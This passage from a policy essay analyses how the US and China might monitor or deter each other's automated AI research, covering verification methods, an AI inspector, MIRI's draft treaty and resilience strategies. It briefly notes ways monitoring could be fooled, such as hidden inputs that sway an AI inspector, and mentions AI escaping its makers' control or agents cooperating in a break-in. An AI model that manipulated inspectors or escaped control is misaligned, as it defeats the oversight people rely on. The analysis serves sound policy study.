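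A state that cannot see a rival's dash may not go to war over it, but the dash can still go ahead. Being unseen protects the racing state from attack, which gives other states a reason to race too. For those who fear a decisive strategic advantage or a loss of control, the absence of an attack would then be poor evidence of safety. On Fearon's view, by contrast, an unseen dash could leave the main nuclear powers in much the same position, and avoiding a mistaken war would matter more than detecting every project.

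The calm could also end suddenly if a secret project is exposed, since staff change jobs, intruders copy files, and a company may want to announce what it has achieved. A government that discovered the project late would have little time to respond and would know that its rival had deceived it. It might then become more suspicious of every other project in that country. In the worked example, with a loss of 300, raising the initial chance of a dash from 10 to 15 per cent makes the state attack even when its alarm is silent. One exposed dash could therefore put harmless laboratories in danger, because a silent alarm would no longer protect them.

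## Inspections and earlier red lines as ways to make progress visible

A government that cannot see what a rival's laboratories are doing may attack harmless projects or miss a real attempt to race ahead. It could try to get inspectors and instruments into the rival's data centres, or it could set its red line at something outsiders can already see, such as a chip factory or a very large data centre.

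### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors at a data centre have to establish that the developer's account of its work is true and complete, with no chips or other sites left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six largely independent ways to check projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three rely on equipment and three on people.

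AI chips could record their own work, with security features that stop the owner from altering the records. Network taps could copy the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the work the developer declared. Sensors such as power meters could show roughly how much computing a site had done. Inspectors would then add up the declared work and check whether it accounted for all the computing.

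Inspectors could test the developer's records by repeating some of the work. The developer would store the program, data and results for each stretch of computing, and inspectors would rerun a random sample on a small cluster that both governments guard. If one record in twenty were false, checking 100 would reveal at least one false record more than 99 per cent of the time. If one in a hundred were false, the chance would be 63 per cent.

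These figures assume that every false record fails the test. But a model can give slightly different output when it runs twice, and a cheat could design code or data to pass a partial repeat. Baker's team lists the second problem as unsolved. Power meters are also imprecise. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent error could hide 5,000 of them, enough for a project of the size these methods are meant to catch.

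The methods that rely on people are protected whistleblower channels, staff interviews, and espionage. They need little new technology and can reveal what managers intend, which no instrument measures. But they work less well when few people know the secret or when those people are loyal to the company, and a company that automates its research needs fewer people.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Could it tell automated research from customer use? |
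|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept by chips | Which programs and models ran | Some security features are common; the full system is unbuilt | Only if inspectors also see what the work was about |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips | Needs suitable devices and ways to analyse the data | It might separate training from serving customers |
| Sensors and repeated work | Total computing, and whether records are true | Needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted clusters | Not if the records are true but vague |
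| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Could start with little preparation | Yes, if someone who knows talks |
| Espionage | Files, messages, plans | In use | Sometimes |
| AI inspector | A verdict on code and commands | Speculative | In principle, yes |

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that a determined state could probably evade the equipment-based methods until engineers had built and tested much more of them. They think states could eventually trust all six methods, but they base this on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, not on trials. Engineers could fit some taps and sensors to existing data centres, but chips with poor security might need replacing. The AI arrangements that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 do not provide for any of this equipment.

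### Telling research from customer service

The AI systems doing research in a software-only loop would spend much of their time reading results and writing code. A customer's programming assistant does the same kind of computing, in which a trained model takes in text and produces text. An inspector who reran the computation could confirm that the chips had run a programming model, as the developer's records said. But accurate records might still not show whether the code was for a customer's website or for the developer's next model.

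The experiments would be easier to notice. Automated researchers have to train trial models, and chips usually exchange much more data during training than when serving customers, so network taps might show training taking up a growing share of a site's computing. Like power readings, they could not show whether AI was directing the research. A developer could also hide the change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could split a large training job among several small, innocent-looking data centres, and that a state in control of its data centres could blur the distinction between training and serving customers.

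Inspectors might learn more from where requests come from and where the answers go. Customers' requests come from outside the company, while a research loop's requests come from inside and lead to changes in the company's own code. A developer could invent customers to disguise its research, but it would need false accounts and people willing to keep them. Checking where the answers go would also bring inspectors close to the code and results the developer most wants to protect.

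### An inspector that reports only a verdict

The MAIM paper suggests having an AI examine the code and commands at the site and report only whether the facility was creating a destabilising model. The AI would then stay there or be erased, so it wouldn't leave with knowledge of the files as a human inspector would.

A yes-or-no verdict carries one bit of information. Daily verdicts for a year would carry 365 bits, while a copy of a large AI model takes up trillions. The host could therefore allow frequent checks while revealing little, provided that only the verdicts left the building.

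Both governments would need to trust the AI inspector. The host would worry that it had a hidden way to send out secrets, and the visiting government would worry that the host had tampered with it or shown it false files. Testing the model beforehand would give only limited assurance, because nobody yet understands a large model's inner workings well enough to be sure how it will behave. It is also fairly easy to write inputs that make today's models do what their developers tried to prevent, and a host could hide such inputs among its files to get a favourable verdict.

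Anthropic has used Claude to measure its own automation, which shows that AI can do part of an inspector's job. But Anthropic wanted an accurate answer, whereas the host of an inspection would have a reason to deceive the inspector.

Even an imperfect automated inspector could make deterrence much easier. In the earlier worked example, a more accurate alarm cut the punishment needed to deter a rival by more than half. But a government would be unwise to bomb a data centre on a machine's verdict alone. It would want to know the reasons for the verdict, and the host might refuse to release them. The two sides could agree in advance that people would inspect more closely after an adverse verdict, so that the host would have to reveal more only then.

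### Moving the red line back

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis suggests drawing the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier development requires. The threat would then stop a rival from developing advanced AI at all, rather than near the end.

An earlier red line gives more warning because the developer has more steps left to complete after crossing it. In the earlier example of a fast loop, the window was six months and the sabotage came three months late. Suppose the data centre also took 18 months to build. If the watching state treated the start of construction as the start of the dash, the window would be 24 months and the sabotage would come with 15 months to spare. The state would probably also notice sooner, because satellites can photograph a building site.

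The watching state would no longer have to work out what the chips were for, because the rule would forbid any large data centre. But the rival would also lose commercial cloud services or drug-discovery projects that needed such a site. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some benefits of advanced AI.

That loss gives the rival less reason to comply, though better visibility may make up for it. In the earlier example with a punishment of 50, a rival that could keep AI work worth 20 held back if the chance of being caught and stopped was above 53 per cent. If the broader ban left it with work worth only 5, that chance would have to be above 63 per cent. A state that can see every large building site, and whose sabotage works nine times in ten, would still have a chance of catching and stopping the rival well above that level.

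The harder problem with an early red line on computing power is that both countries crossed it years ago. A threat can deter a rival from building another data centre, but it would have to be much stronger to make the rival give up the ones it already runs. Agreement is therefore a more promising way than threats to set such a limit.

### A draft treaty

MIRI has drafted one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

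- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the coalition must approve and monitor the training.
- Above 10²⁴, the training is prohibited.

DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it would have been at four times the limit. The coalition would also ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the limit.

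The coalition would first have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers, spies and short-notice inspections. It could not rely on owners to declare their chips, because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding some. New chips would be easier to track, since few companies can make them. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored sites. Tamper-resistant features in the chips might later replace some of this in-person monitoring.

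People could keep using existing AI models, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars. They would have to give up more capable general models, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including the loss of America's lead, harm to industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information, and powers that governments could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think the race to superintelligence could end in human extinction, but a reader who thinks extinction unlikely will find them much too great.

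Monitoring can expose a secret violation but cannot stop a state that breaks the treaty openly. Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and might go on to disrupt the offender's AI development. The threat of sabotage would therefore remain, but governments would have agreed on the red line beforehand and could see much more easily who had crossed it.

### Why a fixed limit wears away

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After a little more than four years at that rate, a training run too small to need approval could produce a model as good as one trained at the upper limit today. The 16 unmonitored chips that now need five years to train such a model would need about three weeks.

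The coalition could lower its thresholds by a factor of three each year, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. A sudden advance would be worse because it could come without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself saved about as much computing as two ordinary years of progress.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better algorithms too. Governments would have to enforce this through intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers, so the treaty would again depend on knowing what happens inside laboratories. They think enforcement could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could also require medium-sized training runs to use approved methods, and treat an unfamiliar method as a sign of forbidden research.

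Automated research weakens both limits. AI can replace many of the researchers whom inspectors would interview, and can do so without another large training run. Scher and colleagues recognise that once a model can do much of AI development, a treaty has to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive inspection. They wrote in November 2025 that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. Nine months later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. METR found that AI still cannot manage the most important stages of training alone, which suggests that the treaty could still help, but that time may be short.

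The chips still in use are also a risk, because a country that left the treaty could quickly put them back to work on frontier AI. If governments dismantled them and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take ten years or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI, and they are optimistic that good monitoring and a firm response would be enough. That seems reasonable for a country that has to gather chips and train a new model, but less so for one that already has a capable model and only has to move its chips from serving customers to research.

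### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals reject inspections, even when both would benefit from restraint, because inspections that reveal enough to confirm a state's compliance can also reveal enough to endanger its security. Suppose inspectors have to see 60 per cent of an arsenal to catch cheating. A deal is possible if an enemy would need to locate 80 per cent of the arsenal to destroy it, but not if locating 40 per cent would be enough. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, the arms races between the two world wars, and the Cold War.

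In their chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look almost the same, so inspectors would have to examine code, training data and plans for using the system. AI is also used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that such an inspection would expose secrets in both. An inspector at a nuclear power station, by contrast, learns little about a country's tanks or its other industries.

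Vaynman and Volpe think these barriers would make inspection of general AI models unworkable whatever the political climate. Baker's team is more hopeful that instruments could settle a narrow question while keeping everything else secret. As long as most of those instruments remain unbuilt, Vaynman and Volpe more accurately describe what governments can do. A trustworthy AI inspector would be the clearest counterexample to their view, because it could examine a large amount of material while disclosing almost none of it.

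One proposal would regulate AI weapons rather than AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to have features that civilian ones lack, such as digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks. Similar choices have made weapons easier to recognise before. Long-range missiles and satellite launchers began as much the same technology, but by the 1970s the American and Soviet governments were putting the missiles in hardened underground silos and launching satellites from open pads.

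Members would supply military AI to their allies only if those allies accepted the rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of a market. American chemical firms supported the treaty against chemical weapons partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year.

The cartel could make an AI-guided missile easier to identify, but it would do little to reveal a dash, because a software-only loop could run in a commercial data centre with no military system to mark. Vaynman and Volpe say their plan works only if nobody can keep a secret advantage for long and being first to AGI does not let a state eliminate its rivals. Those who fear a decisive strategic advantage expect the opposite. The chapter also assumes that commercial pressure will make major breakthroughs fairly public, but Anthropic's faster progress came from models it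 had not released.

### When sabotage makes inspection worth accepting

The argument for a dead zone compares what a state loses by letting inspectors in with what it gains from mutual restraint. MAIM's proponents would add the danger of sabotage if it keeps them out. Let S be the harm from the secrets that inspectors learn, and D the damage that sabotage would do. Let p be the chance of sabotage without inspections, and p′ the chance with them. The state does better to admit inspectors if

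**(p − p′) × D > S**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sabotage would do 100 units of damage to a state and that inspections would cut its probability from 30 to 5 per cent. Inspections would then reduce the expected damage by 25 units, so the state should accept any inspection that reveals secrets worth less than that. The threat of sabotage can therefore make a deal acceptable to both sides when neither would otherwise agree to it.

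If the inspecting state used the inspectors' reports to choose its targets, the chance of sabotage might fall only to 20 per cent. Inspection would then be worth 10, and a state with secrets worth 15 would refuse. Iran accused its enemies of using inspections in this way. The inspecting state therefore has to persuade its rival that it won't carry out sabotage if the inspectors find nothing, and it has to make its first threat believable before it has access. An inspector that reported only a verdict would help with the first task, because it would reveal fewer secrets and little that would help an attacker break in.

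Refusing inspections could also count as evidence. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement could make this lack of cooperation a breach in itself. Removing a network tap would then raise immediate concern, whatever the developer meant to do with its chips. Such a rule is more useful in a treaty both sides have signed than as one side's demand, since a state that never promised access may have many reasons to refuse it.

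### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House wrote of "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese government wrote of AI. The American term does not mean that the two countries agreed on how to handle systems far beyond human ability.

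The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) pointed out that the announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for either country to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The channel was still under development then (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)).

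Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal with accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a government might send a warning if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Each government would first need to make its companies report such events, and the two would have to agree on how serious an event must be to warrant a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

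A rival would learn about failures through the channel but not about a project's overall progress, because automated research that went smoothly would trigger no message. A warning could still reveal some of what the AI can do. For example, if Washington had notified Beijing of the attack on Hugging Face in July, Chinese officials would have learned that hundreds of American AI agents could cooperate in a break-in.

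The channel could do more to prevent false alarms. If one country's runaway AI caused a power grid failure in another, the second government might mistake it for deliberate sabotage, and an early explanation could keep that government from retaliating. Officials might also use the channel to ask about a suspicious project, but a denial would tell them little. Exchanging test methods would show each side what the other considers dangerous, but not how an unreleased model had scored unless the governments also agreed to share results.

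Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this was not in any written statement. Even a written promise would concern the use of weapons and would not let either side see the other's research.

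Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected. The rules may slow Chinese developers, but they may also push those developers from rented machines, whose foreign operators can see some of what customers do, to machines in China that the United States cannot monitor. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, so a treaty like MIRI's is unlikely while he is president. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

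### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have offered a closer view of AI progress than either government has. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator with good access could read the logs, interview staff and follow the work over time, and so could tell automated research from customer service more easily than any instrument could. A permanent team might need far less time than METR's 11 weeks to notice a change.

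Beijing would learn only what the companies let the evaluators publish, and Anthropic would probably withhold much of the most informative evidence, as it did with METR's report. Chinese officials would also have to trust evaluators who worked with an American company's permission, and they might suspect that the American government had influenced the reports. Washington would learn nothing about Chinese laboratories from pledges that bind two American companies.

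Evaluators could make their reports more useful abroad by answering the same few questions at fixed intervals, such as what share of the research AI leads and whether people still choose the experiments. A missing report would then be a warning. The Chinese government would find the answers more convincing if it had helped choose the evaluators, but Anthropic and OpenAI would then have to let evaluators trusted by China see the work the companies most want to keep from it.

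## Strategies that rely less on seeing the rival

Even with evaluators inside some companies, a government may learn of a rival's dash too late to stop it. Researchers at RAND have therefore asked how a country could survive such a surprise. They suggest preparing in advance by strengthening its AI industry, its society and its ability to retaliate, so that its survival would not depend on a timely warning.

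### Riding out a rival's lead

A nuclear-armed country can plan to launch its missiles as soon as sensors report an attack, or it can plan to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Riding out an attack requires submarines or other forces that an enemy cannot easily destroy, but it spares leaders from acting within minutes on a warning that may be false.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the Cold War for a similar approach to AGI. They see danger in an all-out race between countries that expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to develop ways of countering the weapons that a rival's AI might produce, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A rival's lead would then be a setback the country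 could survive.

An unsigned blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes two bodies that Frelinger and Mueller propose. A National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous uses of AI abroad, and a Strategic AI Response Agency would speed up work on countermeasures. According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller think a sprint to AGI makes sense only if five conditions all hold: the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, rivals do not attack beforehand, the lead lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each condition were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five holding would be about a third.

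Rideout assumes that the benefits of AGI will spread gradually, because organisations are slow to change and followers may catch up. The reviewer also finds a contradiction, because Rideout faults MAIM for assuming that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI, yet relies on an intelligence centre to spot dangerous applications early enough to counter them.

Detecting a new weapon is different enough from detecting AI progress to answer much of this objection. Most weapons require work outside a computer, since somebody must build them, test them and train troops to use them. Suppose a rival reaches AGI in month 12 and needs another 24 months to field a new kind of missile. A saboteur would have to find and stop the AI project before month 12. A government following Rideout could miss AGI altogether, notice the missile tests in month 24, spend ten months on a countermeasure and still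 have it ready two months before the missile.

This reasoning does not apply to cyberweapons, which may be ready as soon as an AI has written them. A country has to prepare for them by repairing its own computers beforehand. It can do much of that work without knowing what its rival has, so this part of Rideout depends least on seeing the rival's progress. The reviewer doubts that so much protection would be "relatively low-cost", as Frelinger and Mueller reportedly claim, and thinks it could slow American AI development.

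### What would keep restraint honest

Mazarr proposes a broader strategy, Resilient Equilibrium. He finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's AI that would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He also expects the path to superintelligence to bring a long series of separate dangers, such as an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack on a power grid or an AI that escapes its makers' control. Bombing another great power's data centres would remedy few of these.

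His strategy has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would learn as much as it could about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would build resilience through measures such as adding spare data centres, improving cybersecurity, training the public and practising how to run essential services when systems fail.

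Mazarr's strategy still relies on intelligence about rivals' AI progress, which he expects to become more important than reporting on foreign armed forces. But mistakes would do less harm than under MAIM. A government that overestimated its rival's progress might spend too much on research or defence, whereas under MAIM it might bomb a harmless data centre.

He concedes that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Root's first model points the same way, since each country gains by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. Something therefore has to make sabotage unattractive. Let s be the chance that sabotage works and B its value to the saboteur if it does. Let a be the chance that the victim traces the attack, and P the cost of the victim's response. A government that compares average outcomes will break its promise if

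**s × B > a × P**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 40 to the saboteur, sabotage works half the time, and the victim traces 30 per cent of attacks and responds by inflicting a loss of 50. Sabotage then brings an expected gain of 20 against an expected loss of 15, so the promise fails. If resilience cuts the chance of success to 30 per cent, the expected gain falls to 12 and the promise holds. Tracing half of all attacks would also work, because it would raise the expected loss to 25. The victim can make either improvement without knowing anything about its rival's AI. It mainly has to recognise attacks on its own computers and buildings.

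Both improvements can fail to deter a government that is frightened enough. If it expected to lose everything, it might value successful sabotage at 300. Its expected gain against a resilient target would still be 90, so a response that set it back by 50 could not deter it, even if the victim traced every attack.

Mazarr's promise also covers only sabotage, so either country could keep it while racing to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. It starts with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of a race have in mind, then lowers two of the payoffs.

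| What happens | Payoff to a country, as supporters of racing see it | Payoff after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

A race between the two countries is worth less in the revised version because haste makes several disasters more likely, including war, misuse and loss of control. Haste also harms safety research, since if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Being the only country to race is also worth less, because a lead in AI may be hard to turn into dominance.

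Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is only just true, and only in the strict sense. On the revised payoffs, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but gains 1 by racing if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival is still a reason to race. They look to deterrence and cooperation to change this. For example, if racing carried an extra penalty of 0.3, a country would do better to hold back once it was more than 70 per cent sure that its rival would too. They warn against reading much into the exact payoffs, and the same caution applies to the 70 per cent. Still, a country deciding whether to race needs some view of its rival's plans, whereas it can hold its rival to a promise not to commit sabotage by watching its own systems.

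### Protection, threats and reassurance

A state that fears its rival's AI still has to decide whether an attack is worth the risk. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote Rideout, focuses on that decision in his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. He sorts the ways of preventing an attack into three groups.

A country can protect its AI projects by intercepting attacks, concealing or strengthening the targets, and keeping spare capacity, some of it perhaps in allied countries. These measures work whatever the rival's AI can do. But the country pays for most of them in advance, and an attacker can look for any remaining weak point. Defences may also fail to deter a rival that has almost nothing to lose by attacking, because it may try even with a poor chance of success. Mueller includes attacks on the enemy's means of attack in this group, but these require good intelligence and could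 start a major war between the United States and China.

Threats of retaliation may cost less, especially for a country that already has powerful armed forces. But threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry in return might not be enough. A country that is losing the AI race may gladly accept such damage if its opponent loses more, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen in chess. The victim would then have to threaten something worse, and the attacker may doubt that it would go that far over a limited attack. Threats also do little to deter a saboteur who expects to remain anonymous.

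Reassurance makes peace more attractive. Mueller suggests technology exchanges, joint development and greater openness, and recalls that Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 because they saw their situation as desperate. A country could leave its own AI facilities open to attack, so that its rival could punish it for misusing them. This would work only if the rival believed it could do enough damage, but American facilities are numerous and belong to several private companies. Promised benefits can also stop, and Mueller thinks they work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well.

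He adds that China may not want to attack at all. Its leaders might let American companies pay for the pioneering research, then steal or copy the results and hope to put them to better use. In that case, sabotage would damage research that China expected to benefit from.

RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which reports on an exercise about two countries pursuing AGI, gives some support to Mueller's point that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than the facts. How seriously participants considered options that could destabilise relations with China depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. They also wanted the American government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last. The participants were not heads of government, but better spying on Chinese laboratories would not have settled their disagreement about what the first country would gain.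 A stolen test score shows what a model can do today, but leaders would still have to guess what its owner could use it to do to them.

Mueller therefore advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate AI's military value to an anxious rival. He recognises that the American government has little influence compared with companies that attract investment by promising that AI will be transformative. President Trump's habit of calling AI in general "Super Intelligence" will not reassure a rival either. The advice is sound if the military advantage really is modest. If the advantage is large, a rival will either believe the calmer account and neglect its defences or reject it as deception.

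### When better security hides the project

Stronger security makes an AI project harder to steal from and sabotage, but also harder for other countries to watch. A widely used scale rates security from level 1 to level 5. A developer at level 5 could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote, experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3, and thought that a few months of quick fixes would not be enough to reach level 4 or 5.

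Delaney thinks supporters of MAIM should stop short of level 5 security, so that rivals could still watch a project and interrupt it without missiles. Theft would also keep the gap between countries small, which matters if only a large lead is decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability and suggest that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

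They also explain what might happen if security became very good. AI systems could find and repair flaws in a company's software before foreign intruders could use them, and better surveillance could catch human saboteurs. A rival would then have only the threat of missiles left, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". In their example, a government wrongly believes that its opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. The government fires on the building and risks a nuclear war.

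One argument for strong security is that a network Chinese intelligence can enter may also be open to criminals, terrorists and smaller states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous AI away from such groups, so their strategy requires developers to guard their models closely, but it also requires that rivals be able to see inside. Weak security also tempts a rival to commit sabotage, because the sabotage is more likely to succeed and less likely to be discovered. The milder attacks that weak security keeps possible may accomplish little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had a very large effect, even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces.

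People who want the United States to race have a further reason to favour security. Delaney advises them to strengthen data centres in advance, invest in ways of training AI across many sites, and commit the country to severe retaliation for sabotage. He also recommends trying to convince China that America does not plan to crush it, but China would find that harder to believe if the project were spread over hidden sites.

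The location of data centres raises the same conflict. Delaney advises supporters of MAIM to favour remote sites, away from critical military or civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to war. Mueller mentions placing potential targets near civilians as a way to make a threat of retaliation more believable.

Some protective measures hide much more than others.

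| Measure | What it mainly protects against | What a rival could still see |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger buildings and air defences | Missiles and physical sabotage | As much as before, and the new defences |
| Tighter computer security | Theft and cyberattack | Buildings and power use, but little of the work |
| Hidden or scattered sites | Missiles | Much less, perhaps not even where the project is |
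| Spare chips and backup power | Loss of one site | Most sites, though the total is harder to judge |
| Better tracing of attacks | Anonymous sabotage | As much as before |

Mueller regards better tracing as clearly desirable because it supports retaliation without threatening anyone or hiding anything. Stronger buildings are nearly as good in this respect, although *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that Beijing might see even defensive construction as preparation to break out. Scattering the work over hidden sites reduces visibility the most and gives a rival's analysts reason to suspect every large commercial data centre.

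Tighter computer security is the hardest choice, because the strongest reasons for it have nothing to do with China's ability to monitor AI progress. In principle, a developer could shut out intruders and admit inspectors, so that the other government could still monitor progress without spies. But if companies reached level 5 before anyone had built and agreed on inspection equipment, each government would lose its best source on the other's progress without a replacement. MAIM would then be at its weakest, and a country that had relied on it would need the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend.

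Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence by sabotage to be temporary even if security doesn't improve. As algorithms and chips get better, and developers learn to train models across scattered machines, they will eventually be able to build AI more capable than today's best without large data centres. A rival would then have no obvious building to watch or strike.

### If a loop gave a decisive lead within months

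Resilience cannot help a country once a rival has a decisive strategic advantage. But how large a lead the rival needs depends partly on how well the country has prepared, so good defences could give the country more time to act before the lead becomes decisive.

The earlier model of a software-only loop, in which progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below, shows how long these strategies might delay a decisive lead. Suppose that a developer gains such a lead over an unprepared rival once its software is 32 times as efficient, but over a well-prepared one only at 128 times. Preparation then means that the developer must double its software's efficiency two more times.

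| r | Time for five doublings | Extra time from good defences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 months | About 18 days |
| 1 | 10 months | 4 months |
| 0.7 | 20 months | About 21 months |

The same preparations double the time available in the slowest case but add less than three weeks in the fastest. The reviewer of Rideout has the fastest case in mind when warning that riding out the transition "may merely postpone strategic irrelevance". A country that expected the fastest case would have to finish its defences before the loop began, because it would have no time to adapt them afterwards.

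The table equates efficient software with military power, which may make the danger look more immediate than it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons. Robotics has advanced more slowly than software, so a country with brilliant weapon designs might still have to wait for factories to make them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a very fast loop could escape its makers' control, in which case no country would hold the advantage.

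A country can also fall far behind in AI without losing its ability to retaliate, according to Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that even a state with a massive lead in AGI could not fully impose its will on an adversary able to answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike. If the adversary had 600 warheads and a surprise attack destroyed 95 per cent of them, 30 would remain, enough to destroy many cities. Delaney likewise expects that dozens of warheads could remain usable even after an attack using speculative methods, such as swarms of tiny drones that jam missile launchers.

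A lack of information is part of what prevents a disarming strike today. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker does not know where all the enemy's launchers and submarines are, and its missiles are not fast and precise enough to destroy every silo before the enemy fires. A large lead in AI might provide some of the missing information, speed and precision. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale thinks that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but that an attacker with better AI would find ways to counter them faster. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, which might cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to consider an attack.

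These are forecasts about untried technology, and Fearon's reasons for doubting that a disarming strike could work still apply. For a nuclear power, spending on submarines, mobile launchers and secure communications is therefore a better hedge than trying to match every advance in its rival's AI. A country without nuclear weapons would have to depend on an ally's arsenal.

Nuclear forces still need some warning. Mobile launchers are much harder to find once they have left their bases, but a government sends them out only when it expects trouble. It would look for signs of a coming attack, such as missiles being readied. Those signs are closer to what its intelligence services already watch for than a laboratory's logs are. Submarines already at sea need even less warning.

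A harder problem is that a country could lose its ability to retaliate without knowing it. If a rival secretly used AI to find a way to track submarines, the country would go on trusting a deterrent that no longer worked. Keeping several kinds of nuclear force reduces this risk. If each of three kinds had an independent 10 per cent chance of secretly becoming vulnerable, the chance of all three being vulnerable would be one in a thousand. But one superintelligence could look for ways to defeat all three, so the chances would not be independent and the real risk would be higher.
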